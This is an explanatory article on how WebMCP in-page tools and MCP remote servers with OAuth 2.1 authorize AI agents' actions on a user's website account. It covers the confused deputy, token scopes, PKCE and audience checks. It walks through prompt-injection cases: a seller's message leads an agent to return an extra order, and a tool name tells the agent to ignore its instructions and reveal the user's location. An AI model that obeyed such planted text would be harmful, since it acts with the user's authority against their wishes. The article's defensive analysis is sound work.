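# Browser sessions and OAuth grants as the authority behind AI agents' calls to website tools

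## Two ways a website can let an agent act for a user

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions for a user. When an action involves the user's account on a website, the site needs a basis for treating the agent's request as the user's own. There are two designs for this. The first is WebMCP, a proposed browser feature that lets a web page offer functions to an agent working in the user's browser. These functions run within the user's existing login on that site. The second combines the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, with OAuth 2.1, the newest draft of a long-established framework for delegating access to accounts. In this design, the site runs a separate server for agents, and the agent's software sends that server a credential the user approved beforehand.

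A customer of an online shop might tell an agent to return order 1042 and do nothing else. The customer's account also holds other orders, a saved card and delivery addresses, none of which the agent needs for this task. The shop has written a tool for returns. A tool is a named function with a description in ordinary language and an input schema (a formal list of the values it accepts). A typical tool, `bookSlot` on Google Chrome Labs' demonstration site *WebMCP*, reserves a 30-minute consultation and takes a date, a time, a name and an email address. The agent calls it by giving the tool's name and those four values. The shop's tool, say `start_return`, needs only an order number.

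So the agent's call contains only the tool's name, `start_return`, and the order number, 1042. The agent's side of the call would look much the same whether the shop puts the tool in its web page (an in-page tool) or on a server that agents reach over the internet (a remote tool server). Neither the name nor the number establishes that the caller may return the order, so that authority has to come from somewhere else.

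### Cookies, sessions and origins

Browsers and web servers communicate through HTTP, which does not itself link one request to the next. So when the customer logs in, the shop's server sends the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that usually contains a long random identifier. The browser stores the cookie and sends it back with later requests to the shop, and the server uses the identifier to find the customer's account. This logged-in state is called a session, and it lasts until the customer logs out or the server lets it expire.

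A valid cookie shows that the request came from a browser where the customer logged in, but not whether a click, a script in the page or an agent triggered it.

Browsers also separate websites by origin, the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address, such as `https://shop.example`. Scripts from one origin cannot read pages from another, so a news site cannot read the order history open in the next tab. The same limits apply to in-page tools. According to Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026), a tool has the same access as the rest of the page's code, can use the user's signed-in state, and does not bypass the site's own checks. If the customer can return order 1042 by clicking, `start_return` can return it too, without a new permission.

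### What OAuth was made for

OAuth was created to solve a different problem. To read someone's mail or contacts at another service, a program once had to ask for the person's password. The password gave the program access to the whole account, and the only sure way to revoke that access was to change the password, which also locked out every other program that used it.

With OAuth, the user logs in at the service itself and approves a named program, called the client. The service records this permission, called the grant, and issues an access token, which the client sends with its requests instead of a password. The token can carry scopes, which are labels for the kinds of operations it permits, such as `orders:read` for viewing orders. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) describes the same use for agents, with an agent calling a protected server for a user without ever holding the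 user's password or a long-lived key.

MCP recommends a single method, OAuth, instead of leaving each server to pick its own. A blog post from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, explains that the protocol should let many clients connect to many servers without prior coordination, and that OAuth was already in wide use. The protocol's rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), still make authorization optional. A shop could let any agent search its products without a token, but to handle a return, the server has to establish whose order it is.

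### The same return, twice

On the in-page route, the request that reaches the shop might look like this, shortened to the lines that matter:

```http
POST /orders/1042/return HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Cookie: session=8f3ac1...
```

When the agent called `start_return` through the browser, the page's own code sent this request and the browser added the cookie. The shop's "Return this order" button could produce exactly the same lines.

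On the remote route the agent's software contacts the tool server directly. Leaving out some required details, and following the layout of a sample call in Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update*, the request looks roughly like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.shop.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGci...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: start_return

{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
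  "params": { "name": "start_return",
              "arguments": { "order_id": "1042" } } }
```

Here the third line authorizes the request, as the cookie does in a browser session. The token comes from a grant to a particular client, so the shop's record identifies both the customer and the agent's software. The server must also check that the token was issued for it and not for another service. If the grant covers only `orders:read`, the server can refuse the return, even though the customer could make it while logged in at the website.

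### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

A cookie is the standard example of ambient authority, which attaches to every request automatically, no matter who chose the request. The danger of ambient authority predates the web. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a story he calls nearly true from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory named SYSX. The compiler collected usage statistics in a file there, so the operators gave it permission to write to files in SYSX. The directory also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the billing file's name chose BILL. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

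No single step was faulty. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who had started it, and it had no way to specify which one to use for which file. A confused deputy is a program like this, which uses one party's authority on a target chosen by another without checking that the authority and the target belong together. UT Austin's teaching slides on the case, *Confused Deputy*, attribute the problem to too much ambient authority.

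Hardy finds the obvious fixes inadequate. Having the compiler refuse the name BILL would leave other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and having it refuse everything in SYSX would block users who had legitimate access to files there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and conveys the right to write to it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the debugging file. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no such capability to hand over, even if they knew the file's name.

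The agent at the shop is in much the same position as the compiler. Suppose a seller's message on the orders page tells any AI assistant to return order 1043 as well, and the agent follows it as if the customer had written it. This is called prompt injection. The page sends a second request, and the browser attaches the cookie. The shop confirms that order 1043 belongs to this customer and starts the return. The request passes every check and uses the customer's authority, even though the seller chose which order to return.

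This attack is related to an older one, cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The usual defences check which site a request came from. They do not help here, because an in-page tool runs in the shop's own page.

An access token does not solve the problem by itself either. MCP requires the client to send the token with every HTTP request to the server, so within that server the token is nearly as ambient as a cookie. A token that allows returns lets the agent return order 1043 as well as order 1042. But a token with no scope for changing addresses does limit the damage, because the agent cannot redirect a parcel, however persuasive the seller's message. The closest thing to Hardy's remedy would be task-bound authorization, which permits only this one operation on order 1042, and neither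 a session cookie nor an ordinary scope provides it.

### Why the in-page route arose

OAuth was made to give third parties limited access, and the desire for a route without it is usually traced to a problem at Amazon. Arcade's *Alex Nahas built MCP inside a browser at Amazon*, adapted from an interview, recounts that Nahas was a backend engineer there when MCP took hold in early 2025. The company put thousands of tools for its internal services behind what was effectively one MCP server. The number of tools was a nuisance, but authorization was the main obstacle, because MCP had adopted OAuth 2.1 and, by this account, almost none of Amazon's internal services had implemented it.

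Amazon's employees had already signed in to those services in their browsers through a company-wide login, so Nahas moved the tools into the browser too. His MCP-B (B for browser) ran MCP inside a web application's own JavaScript and passed messages to a Chrome extension, so that each tool call could rely on the employee's existing session.

The story depends on Nahas's own account, and Arcade sells software for running MCP tools. Discussion notes from the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group repeat it in a milder form (internal services "had not widely implemented" OAuth 2.1), but they also cite an interview with Nahas. The motive is still plausible. Nahas was trying to make employees' existing access work with agents, not to give agents less access than the employees had.

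Jason McGhee had independently built an early version of a similar idea under the name WebMCP, and teams at Google and Microsoft had their own prototypes. Patrick Brosset of Microsoft's Edge team presented the two companies' joint proposal in August 2025, and Nahas joined the effort. Google opened an early preview in a test version of Chrome on 10 February 2026.

The shared name "MCP" causes confusion. The W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, compares a page with tools to an MCP server whose tools run in the page. The Knowledge Representation group's notes call that comparison misleading. WebMCP borrows MCP's idea of a tool but not its message format or authorization. Instead, the page inherits the browser's session, an approach the notes describe as elegant for usability but "providing no protocol-level guarantees".

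### Where the two stand in December 2026

WebMCP is still a draft, written in a community group hosted by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's technical standards. Companies and individuals can develop proposals in these groups without the W3C's endorsement, and the draft is neither a W3C standard nor on the track to become one. *WebMCP*, documentation from the website-auditing company Lumar, lists a version dated 24 November 2026, so the text is still changing. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) reports that the editors cut two of the draft's functions in March, replaced another some weeks later, and moved the whole interface from one browser object to another.

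Browsers offer WebMCP on trial. In an origin trial, a site registers for a token that switches on an experimental feature for its visitors for a limited time. Chrome's trial began with version 149, and Nabors gave version 156 as its last. An unofficial community guide, also titled *WebMCP*, still listed Chrome's trial on 5 November. It recorded support in ChatGPT's desktop application and experimental support in the Brave browser, while the makers of Firefox and Safari had yet to take a position. According to Microsoft's documentation of 2 December, WebMCP can be tested in Edge from version 159, through an origin trial or a developer setting, and its design may change. Few sites seem to have used WebMCP. Lumar cites a July 2026 survey that found almost no deployment outside demonstrations, though the survey predates the campaign for WebMCP that OpenAI and its partners began in September.

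MCP is much further along. Its current specification, dated 28 July 2026, is the fifth, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) puts downloads of the main software kits at close to half a billion a month. Automated builds inflate these figures, but Anthropic's directory also lists more than 950 servers.

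One of the July changes removed what the Model Context Protocol calls protocol-level sessions, which linked a client's successive messages to a server. These sessions were unrelated to a user's login at a website, and removing them leaves the OAuth grant in place.

No later revision has appeared. In *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced on 11 November that the protocol would move to two releases a year and that preparations for the next were under way. In the August roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers acknowledge that authorization today is "built around a person approving access in a browser". They want to add ways for servers to recognise agents that run with their own identities, and for agents to pass narrower authority on to sub-agents.

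### What to ask of each design

The customer told the agent to return order 1042 and do nothing else, and the second part of that instruction tests both designs. The first question is whether the customer or the shop can limit the agent to returns, or better, to this return. Microsoft's documentation notes that WebMCP does not stop an agent from using a site's other controls. The second is when the customer is asked for consent and how much that consent covers. The third is whether the customer can later withdraw the agent's access, preferably without logging out of the shop or disabling other programs. The fourth is whether the shop can tell from its records who requested a return, the customer or the agent, if the customer does not remember requesting one for order 1043.

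## How an in-page tool runs on the user's logged-in session

The shop's customer is logged in and has the orders page open in Chrome. As the page loads, its JavaScript registers the returns tool with the browser:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "start_return",
  description: "Start a return for one of the customer's orders.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: { order_id: { type: "string" } },
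    required: ["order_id"]
  },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
  execute: async ({ order_id }, { signal }) => {
    const path = `/orders/${encodeURIComponent(order_id)}/return`;
    const reply = await fetch(path, { method: "POST", signal });
    return reply.ok ? `Return started for order ${order_id}.`
                    : `The shop refused the return (${reply.status}).`;
  }
});
```

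The agent sees the tool's name, description, input schema and annotations. It does not need to see the `execute` function, which the browser runs when the agent calls the tool. That function is the shop's own code, and here it does the same job as the "Return this order" button. Google hopes tools will be "just thin wrappers around existing code", according to its trial notice on Chromestatus, Chrome's feature tracker. A site can also turn an HTML form into a tool by adding a few attributes.

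### One call, step by step

The browser first checks a tool when the page registers it. Under the spring 2026 draft by the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group, a tool's name can be up to 128 characters long and contain only unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and full stops. The browser rejects a name already in use on the page, an empty description, or a schema that it cannot convert to JSON, the text format used to send the data. It does not check whether the description matches what the function does or ask the customer to approve the tool.

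The agent then needs the list of tools. A browser agent gets it from the browser. In Gemini in Chrome, Google's built-in agent, the model receives the page's whole list again at every turn of its planning, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the minutes of the community group's call on 25 June. A script can also list and call tools by hand, which makes the next two steps easy to see:

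```js
const tools = await document.modelContext.getTools();
const tool = tools.find(t => t.name === "start_return");
await document.modelContext.executeTool(tool, { order_id: "1042" });
```

The agent has now chosen the tool and filled in the order number. The schema only requires `order_id` to be a string, so "1043" is as valid as "1042". The shop could write a stricter schema that accepts only orders still eligible for return, but it can't limit the schema to the order the customer mentioned, because the page has no access to the customer's conversation with the agent.

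Next the browser runs `execute` with the agent's values. The group's *security privacy questionnaire*, a self-review it approved in June 2026 for outside reviewers, describes these functions as ordinary JavaScript running in the page that registered them. The call to `fetch` goes to the shop's own origin, so the browser adds the session cookie automatically. Sites commonly make such cookies unreadable by scripts. The tool can then use the customer's login but cannot copy the cookie, and the agent never receives it.

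The shop's server protects the account by checking that order 1042 belongs to the logged-in customer and that the return period is still open. It would refuse a stranger's order number but accept order 1043, which also belongs to the customer. The function then sends a sentence back to the agent, which reads it and decides what to do next.

### Which pages can register a tool, and which can see it

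WebMCP works only in a secure context, which in practice means a page loaded over HTTPS. Without HTTPS encryption, anyone along the network path could rewrite the page's script and register their own tools. Chrome also requires origin isolation. It disables WebMCP on pages that keep `document.domain` enabled, an old browser feature that lets pages on related subdomains relax the boundary between them. According to the WebMCP overview from Chrome for Developers (2026), this keeps a page's origin stable for as long as its tools exist.

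Many pages also contain frames, which are pages displayed inside other pages. The shop might use a frame to show a payment company's form. A permission policy determines which browser features a page and its frames may use, and the one for WebMCP is called `tools`. By default, it lets the main page and frames from the same origin register tools, and blocks frames from other origins. The shop can make an exception by adding `allow="tools"` to a frame, but this does not cover everything the frame loads later. A browser test on Searchfox, Mozilla's code-search site, checks that registration fails after a frame moves to an origin outside the policy.

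A separate setting, `exposedTo`, controls which other origins can see and call a tool. If the shop leaves it out, no other origin can. To let an embedded chat assistant from `https://helpdesk.example` handle returns, the shop lists that origin in `exposedTo` when it registers `start_return`. Klepper and Beaufort's *Imperative API* (2026), Chrome's guide to the JavaScript interface, explains that the assistant must also name the shop's origin when it asks for tools. The assistant, which runs another company's code, can then start returns using the customer's logged-in session.

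The browser's own agent doesn't need an entry in `exposedTo`, because `registerTool` makes tools available to it by default. Chrome accepts only web origins in that list, so the shop cannot use it to admit one company's browser agent and exclude another's. The questionnaire mentions a possible entry for agents built into browsers, but the group had not yet agreed on a name for it.

The group argued over these defaults in April 2026. Johann Hofmann of Google described a hostile page that embeds a bank's site, which offers tools for making transactions, in a frame. The hostile page would only have to persuade the user's agent to call one of those tools, not call it directly. Hofmann wanted tools in such frames hidden from agents as well as from the surrounding page, unless the site chose otherwise. Dominic Farolino, who had presented the design, replied that an attacker could equally trick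 the user into clicking, and that a site with tools should be careful about who embeds it. W3C's minutes of 16 April record the decision to combine `exposedTo` with a permission policy.

That combination stops the hostile page's scripts from calling the bank's tools. It gives less protection against the attack Hofmann described, because the attacker controls the page that grants `allow="tools"`. If the user is logged in inside the frame, the bank has to protect itself by forbidding other sites to embed it or by registering no tools when they do.

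### How long a tool lasts

A tool exists only as long as the page that registered it. When the customer moves to another page, `start_return` is no longer available, and the new page has to register its own tools. If the browser keeps the old page in memory for the Back button, it keeps the page's tools too, but no agent can call them until the customer goes back to that page. The group has discussed letting tools survive a move between pages of the same site, but in June it agreed only to investigate the idea.

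The page can also remove a tool earlier. It passes a cancellation signal when it registers the tool and triggers that signal when the tool no longer applies, for instance when the last order on the page has passed its return date. Since version 153, Chrome has let a page remove a tool without breaking a call in progress. The `signal` in the example above is separate and lets the user or the agent cancel a running call.

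Closing the tab removes `start_return` but doesn't log the customer out. The cookie remains valid until the session ends, so the shop's ordinary pages still work for any person or program using that browser.

### What the annotations tell an agent

A site can attach annotations to a tool, and three of them concern safety. They are yes-or-no values that the shop's developer sets.

| Annotation | What the site declares | Example at the shop | Intended use |
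|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool reads information and changes nothing | Looking up an order's status | The agent can decide whether to call without asking |
| `consequentialHint` | The tool does something significant or hard to reverse | Starting a return | The agent or browser can ask the user first |
| `untrustedContentHint` | The result contains text the site does not vouch for | Showing a seller's messages | The agent can treat the text with more suspicion |

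All three annotations default to "no". For `readOnlyHint` this is cautious, because an agent will assume that an unlabelled tool may change something. The other two defaults are less cautious, because a developer who forgets to set them has in effect declared that the tool does nothing serious and that its output needs no special care.

The shop's server never receives these values, so if a developer marked `start_return` as read-only by mistake, the function would still send its request and the server would start the return. According to the questionnaire, an agent might also skip a confirmation because the tool is marked read-only. Jones (2025), commenting in a W3C security discussion, quoted a warning that nothing guarantees a tool's declared intent "matches its actual behavior", and asked for a separate layer to test one against the other, but WebMCP has none.

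Even a tool correctly labeled read-only can pose a privacy risk. The tool security guide from Chrome for Developers (2026) gives the example of `getFavoriteProducts`, which changes nothing but reveals the user's tastes to whoever calls it.

According to W3C's minutes of 14 May, the group had trouble deciding what `consequentialHint` should mean, and members tested "reversible", "destructive" and "consequential" against examples. Drafting an email is reversible and sending it is not, but nobody was sure about a calendar invitation sent to other people. Farolino suggested explaining the risk in the tool's description instead. Hofmann objected that the hint was "not meant for the model". He wanted a fixed value that the software around the model could act on, because the group trusted the model less than that software. This is a good argument for a separate annotation. A browser that always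 asks the user before a consequential call provides a real check, but only for tools whose developers label them correctly.

### Huang's concerns, and what changed

Several of these features address concerns that Victor Huang of Microsoft raised with the group in November 2025. Huang's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (2025) assumes that agents inherit the user's identity from the browser, may hold personal details such as browsing history and payment information, and can carry context from one website to another.

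Huang first covered prompt injection, showing hostile instructions hidden in a tool's name, in its output, and in the values an agent sends to a site. In one example, a weather tool's name included text telling the agent to ignore its instructions and reveal the user's location. The draft's naming rules would now reject that name because it contains spaces and angle brackets, but they don't restrict the description, which is free text. For hostile output, sites can now use `untrustedContentHint`. Huang told the group in December 2025 that hostile input might not be WebMCP's concern yet, because the attack would target a site that feeds the input to its own language model. Hofmann favoured leaving it out of the threat model and perhaps adding a note to the specification.

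Huang's next concern was privacy. A clothes shop could offer `get_dresses(size, price)`, which is harmless, or a version that also has parameters for the user's age, location and whether they are pregnant. An agent that knows these details might fill them all in to be helpful, and the shop could then build a profile of a visitor who had typed nothing. The interface itself still does nothing to prevent this. The questionnaire warns the makers of agents about the problem and argues that it is no worse with WebMCP than with other kinds of tools.

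The last concern was ambiguity. A tool called `finalizeCart` might display the cart or pay for it. If the user only wanted to look and the agent bought everything, Huang asked, is the agent at fault for guessing wrong, or the site for choosing the name? According to the slides, this is not really a security matter, but it has had a practical result in Chrome's documentation, where misrepresenting a user's intent is listed as a reason for `consequentialHint`. The hint marks the call as serious for the agent, but it does not settle who is responsible for a mistake.

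The written specification moved more slowly. The group accepted Huang's considerations as a separate document by December, but Di Maio found that the security section of the 27 February 2026 draft contained only a note to fill it in. In May the group discussed moving Huang's text into the specification, and in June it approved its security material for outside review. According to the questionnaire, the draft still had no binding guidance against the misuse of tools for sensitive operations, and its analysis of agents carrying data between sites was unfinished. By 20 August the W3C's architecture, privacy and security reviewers had not yet given their verdicts, according to W3C's August minutes, although a draft threat model was circulating.

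### Offered tools and enforced limits

Suppose the shop registers `start_return` and a tool for checking an order's status, but none for changing an address. An agent that can only call tools could not redirect a parcel. Many browser agents can also operate a page with simulated clicks and typing, which Chrome's documentation calls actuation. They can open the account page, type a new address and press "Save". The browser attaches the same cookie as before, and the server treats the request as an address change by a logged-in customer. Leaving out the tool makes the change less convenient for these agents but does not prevent it.

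Instead of clicking or using WebMCP, an extension with permission for a site can run its own JavaScript there, according to Chrome's guidance as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents Chrome Warns*. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the general point that adding an agent to a browser gives the agent the user's access to data and credentials.

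At a W3C meeting on 11 December 2025, the group discussed permissions for destructive tools. According to the minutes, James Garbutt pointed out that an agent could already inject a script into a page and do as much damage as any tool. Brandon Walderman agreed that a malicious agent could drive the page through Chrome's debugging interface, but he saw the aim as protecting the great majority of people, who use an ordinary browser. That aim is reasonable, but it relies on the agent's maker to follow the rules.

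Defenders of the design can reply that the site's own code can still inspect every argument and refuse any call. How much this helps depends on where the site puts the check and what other routes the agent has.

A check on the server applies however the request was made. If the shop refuses all returns after 30 days, or asks for the password again before any change of address, an agent cannot avoid the rule by clicking instead of calling a tool. But the rule also applies to the customer. The server receives the same cookie whether the customer or the agent acts, so it cannot reliably enforce a rule such as "the customer may return order 1043, but the agent may not".

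A check inside `execute` can be stricter because it applies only to calls made through the tool. The shop could let the tool return only one order per visit, or have it refuse expensive items and send the customer to the ordinary page. These limits work well against honest mistakes, such as when an agent misreads an order number and tries again. They do little against an agent misled by a seller's message, because that agent can press the button on the ordinary page instead.

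The list of tools does set a firm limit in one common case, when an assistant runs in a frame from another origin. The helpdesk assistant runs in such a frame, so the browser stops it from reading the shop's page or clicking anything there. It can use the customer's account through that page only by calling the tools the shop has exposed to it. A browser agent would be similarly limited if its maker or the browser removed its ability to click and navigate, but the shop cannot impose that limit by registering fewer tools.

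The shop lacks a way to give the agent less authority than the customer has. *Known Security Issues With WebMCP*, a list of problems with an early version, proposed letting users "grant agents reduced permissions compared to their own access". Chrome's interface had no such setting in late November 2026. To limit the agent's authority, the shop would have to give it a separate credential in place of the customer's cookie.

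## How a remote tool server obtains and checks an OAuth grant

On the remote route, the separate credential is an access token. Suppose the customer now uses a desktop assistant, which OAuth calls the client. An authorization server, `login.shop.example`, logs the customer in, records the grant and issues the token. The shop's tool server, `mcp.shop.example`, only accepts tokens. The shop can run both servers or have another company run the authorization server.

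Authorization is optional in MCP, but a server that uses it over HTTP should follow the protocol's OAuth rules, which include many firm requirements. Most of these requirements predate the July 2026 specification. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorization in that release and regards them as clarifications of established OAuth practice.

### Finding the authorization server

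Suppose the shop lets anyone read its list of tools. The assistant has found `start_return` there and calls it for order 1042 without a token. The server refuses:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.shop.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  scope="returns:create"
```

Status 401 means that the request needs a valid token. The `scope` value names the permission for this call, and `resource_metadata` is the address of a short file about the tool server. If the address is missing, the client tries standard locations under `/.well-known/`. The file looks like this:

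```json
{
  "resource": "https://mcp.shop.example/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.shop.example"]
}
```

The assistant then fetches a second file, this time from the authorization server:

```json
{
  "issuer": "https://login.shop.example",
  "authorization_endpoint": "https://login.shop.example/authorize",
  "token_endpoint": "https://login.shop.example/token",
  "code_challenge_methods_supported": ["S256"],
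  "client_id_metadata_document_supported": true,
  "authorization_response_iss_parameter_supported": true
}
```

With these two files, the assistant can start a login at a shop it has never used. Dissanayaka (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that the client no longer has to guess where to get a token, and nobody can direct it to the wrong server.

The client is still following addresses from an unknown server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the file's `issuer` value to be identical to the one the client used to build the file's address. A file at `attacker.example` that lists a legitimate company as its issuer fails this test. A malicious tool server could also supply addresses inside the client's private network to get the client to fetch confidential data. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires clients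 hosted on servers to guard against this, for instance by refusing private network addresses.

### Identifying the client

Before the customer can approve anything, the authorization server needs the client's name to show the customer and a redirect address to send the result to. Traditionally, a developer registers these details in advance and receives a client ID. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) still ranks a pre-registered ID first if the client has one. But any assistant may connect to any tool server, and no developer can register with every authorization server. Slides from the IETF, the body that standardises OAuth, describe the same difficulty for apps that connect to self-hosted WordPress or Mastodon sites.

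MCP's earlier solution was Dynamic Client Registration, in which the client sends its details to an open address and immediately receives an ID. MCP's maintainers explain in a blog post why this worked badly. Each installation registers separately, so one person using the same assistant on Windows and on a Mac creates two records, and an administrator may find hundreds or thousands of entries for a single application. Anyone on the internet can add to the database, and its size has no natural limit. The authorization server also has no safe way to tell a client that its ID has expired.

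Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* records that the July 2026 specification deprecated the method. Older authorization servers can still use it for now. The list of deprecated features from Model Context Protocol (2026) allows the method to be removed in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027.

The replacement is the Client ID Metadata Document. The client's ID is itself a web address, where the developer publishes a file:

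```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

The authorization server fetches this file when a login begins. It checks that `client_id` matches the file's address exactly and accepts only the redirect addresses the file lists. Every copy of the assistant can use the same ID at every authorization server, so nobody has to keep a register of installations.

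The file shows that whoever controls `assistant.example` published these details. A shop can accept any client with such a file or, as the original Model Context Protocol proposal suggests, accept only clients from domains it trusts. An attacker can still publish a file at another domain and call the client "Example Assistant", so the domain is better evidence of who is behind the client than the name is.

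Even the domain is little proof of a desktop program's identity, because the redirect address `127.0.0.1` points to the customer's own computer, where a malicious program could present the real assistant's ID and wait for the result. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that metadata documents alone cannot prevent this. It requires the authorization server to display the host name of the redirect address and recommends an extra warning for local addresses. The maintainers' blog post proposes a stronger remedy, a short-lived signed statement from the developer's own servers confirming that the program is genuine. This would work with either registration method, because switching from one to the other mostly solved a record-keeping problem.

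### The browser visit and the one-time code

The assistant now generates a random secret, computes a hash of it, and opens the customer's browser at the authorization server. The address is long, so the request appears here over several lines:

```http
GET /authorize?response_type=code
  &client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Foauth%2Fclient.json
  &redirect_uri=http%3A%2F%2F127.0.0.1%3A3000%2Fcallback
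  &scope=returns%3Acreate
  &state=k7QzT1...
  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.shop.example%2Fmcp HTTP/1.1
Host: login.shop.example
```

The customer logs in and approves the request on the shop's own page. The authorization server then sends the browser back to the assistant with a one-time code:

```http
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
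Location: http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback?code=p93Lx...
  &state=k7QzT1...&iss=https%3A%2F%2Flogin.shop.example
```

The assistant exchanges the code for a token in a direct request, which does not pass through the browser:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.shop.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=authorization_code&code=p93Lx...
&client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Foauth%2Fclient.json
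&code_verifier=dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.shop.example%2Fmcp
```

The code is the weak point, because the browser and the operating system carry it and other programs may intercept it. Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal (2015), in *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients*, describe an attack of this kind that had already occurred in practice. A malicious phone app claims the same type of redirect address as a legitimate one and receives its code. Their defence, PKCE (pronounced "pixy"), uses the secret and its hash:

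```text
code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA256(code_verifier))
```

SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any input into a 256-bit value that nobody can feasibly reverse. BASE64URL encodes the result in characters that are safe in a web address. The two values in the shop's messages come from the standard's worked example. The authorization server stores the challenge, `E9Mel...`, along with the code. When the assistant later sends the verifier, `dBjft...`, the server hashes and encodes it, and issues a token only if the result equals the challenge. A program that intercepts the code, and even the first request, still lacks the verifier it needs to get a token.

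PKCE also has a weaker mode called "plain", in which the challenge is the verifier itself, so it offers no protection against anyone who can see the first request. MCP clients must use the hashed mode if they are technically able to, and must abandon the login if the authorization server's file does not list PKCE support.

PKCE only establishes that the program finishing the exchange is the one that started it. An attacker who starts a login with their own client and persuades the customer to approve it will have the right verifier, so protection has to come from checks on the client's identity and from the customer noticing what is on the approval page.

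The assistant chose the `state` value at random for this login and should discard any answer that lacks it. Otherwise, an attacker could send the assistant a code from a different login and connect it to the wrong account.

The last value in the answer, `iss`, prevents a mix-up attack. Suppose the assistant also uses a tool server whose authorization server belongs to an attacker. The assistant starts a login there, but the attacker's server redirects the browser to the shop's login page. The customer approves, and the shop returns a code. The assistant sends that code to the attacker's server because it started the login there. PKCE does not help, because the assistant sends the verifier along with the code.

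In *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification*, Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett specify the remedy. The authorization server includes its identifier in its response, and the client compares it with the one it expected before sending the code anywhere. Here the assistant expected the attacker's server but receives `login.shop.example`, so it stops. The identifier is unsigned, but Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett argue that it does not need a signature because anyone who could alter the response could already read the code in it.

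Since July, MCP clients have had to make this comparison whenever `iss` is present. If the authorization server's metadata file states that the server sends `iss`, but the response doesn't include it, the client must reject the response. Authorization servers are advised, but not required, to send `iss`. If a server neither states that it sends `iss` nor includes it, the client continues without this protection. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, a later revision is expected to make `iss` compulsory.

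### What the shop checks on each call

The assistant now has an access token. The format is up to the authorization server, but many use a signed JSON document, which in this case might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "customer-58213",
  "aud": "https://mcp.shop.example/mcp",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "scope": "returns:create",
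  "exp": 1796486400
}
```

The assistant repeats its call for order 1042 and includes the token in the `Authorization` header, as it does in every later request. The tool server checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, that it comes from an authorization server the shop trusts, and that it was issued for this tool server. If any check fails, the server returns another 401. If the token is valid but lacks the necessary scope, the server normally returns 403, and the client can request the missing scope. The shop then checks, as it does on the website, whether order 1042 belongs to customer 58213.

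The `aud` value, short for audience, comes from the `resource` parameter that the assistant sent during the login. Suppose the customer also connects the assistant to a recipe site that uses the same login provider as the shop. A dishonest recipe site could take the token it receives and present it to the shop. The token would be genuine and come from a provider the shop trusts, but the audience check would reject it because its `aud` value names the recipe site. Dissanayaka considers audience confusion the most common exploit in production, but the article gives no figures.

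Clients must send `resource` even to authorization servers that ignore it. A token from such a server may name no audience, so the tool server must confirm some other way that the token is meant for it, or refuse it. Even with an audience restriction, if someone steals the shop's token from the assistant's storage, the shop will accept it until it expires. The rules recommend short token lifetimes for this reason.

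The server also checks the request itself. The assistant puts the tool's name in the `Mcp-Name` header as well as in the body, so that a gateway in front of the server can read it without opening the body. A dishonest client could name a harmless tool in the header and `start_return` in the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to reject requests whose two names differ. A shop can also have the order number copied into a header, and a gateway could then apply its own rule to order 1042.

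The July specification removed protocol-level sessions, so a server that has to remember something between calls gives the client a reference, such as a shopping cart number, and the client sends it back as an ordinary value. The server must not accept the reference as proof of who is calling, and should tie it to the user named in the token. A stranger who guesses a cart number then can't use the cart, but an agent with the customer's token can use any of that customer's carts. With Hardy's capabilities, by contrast, holding the reference is what gives a program the right to use it.

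### When the tool server calls another service

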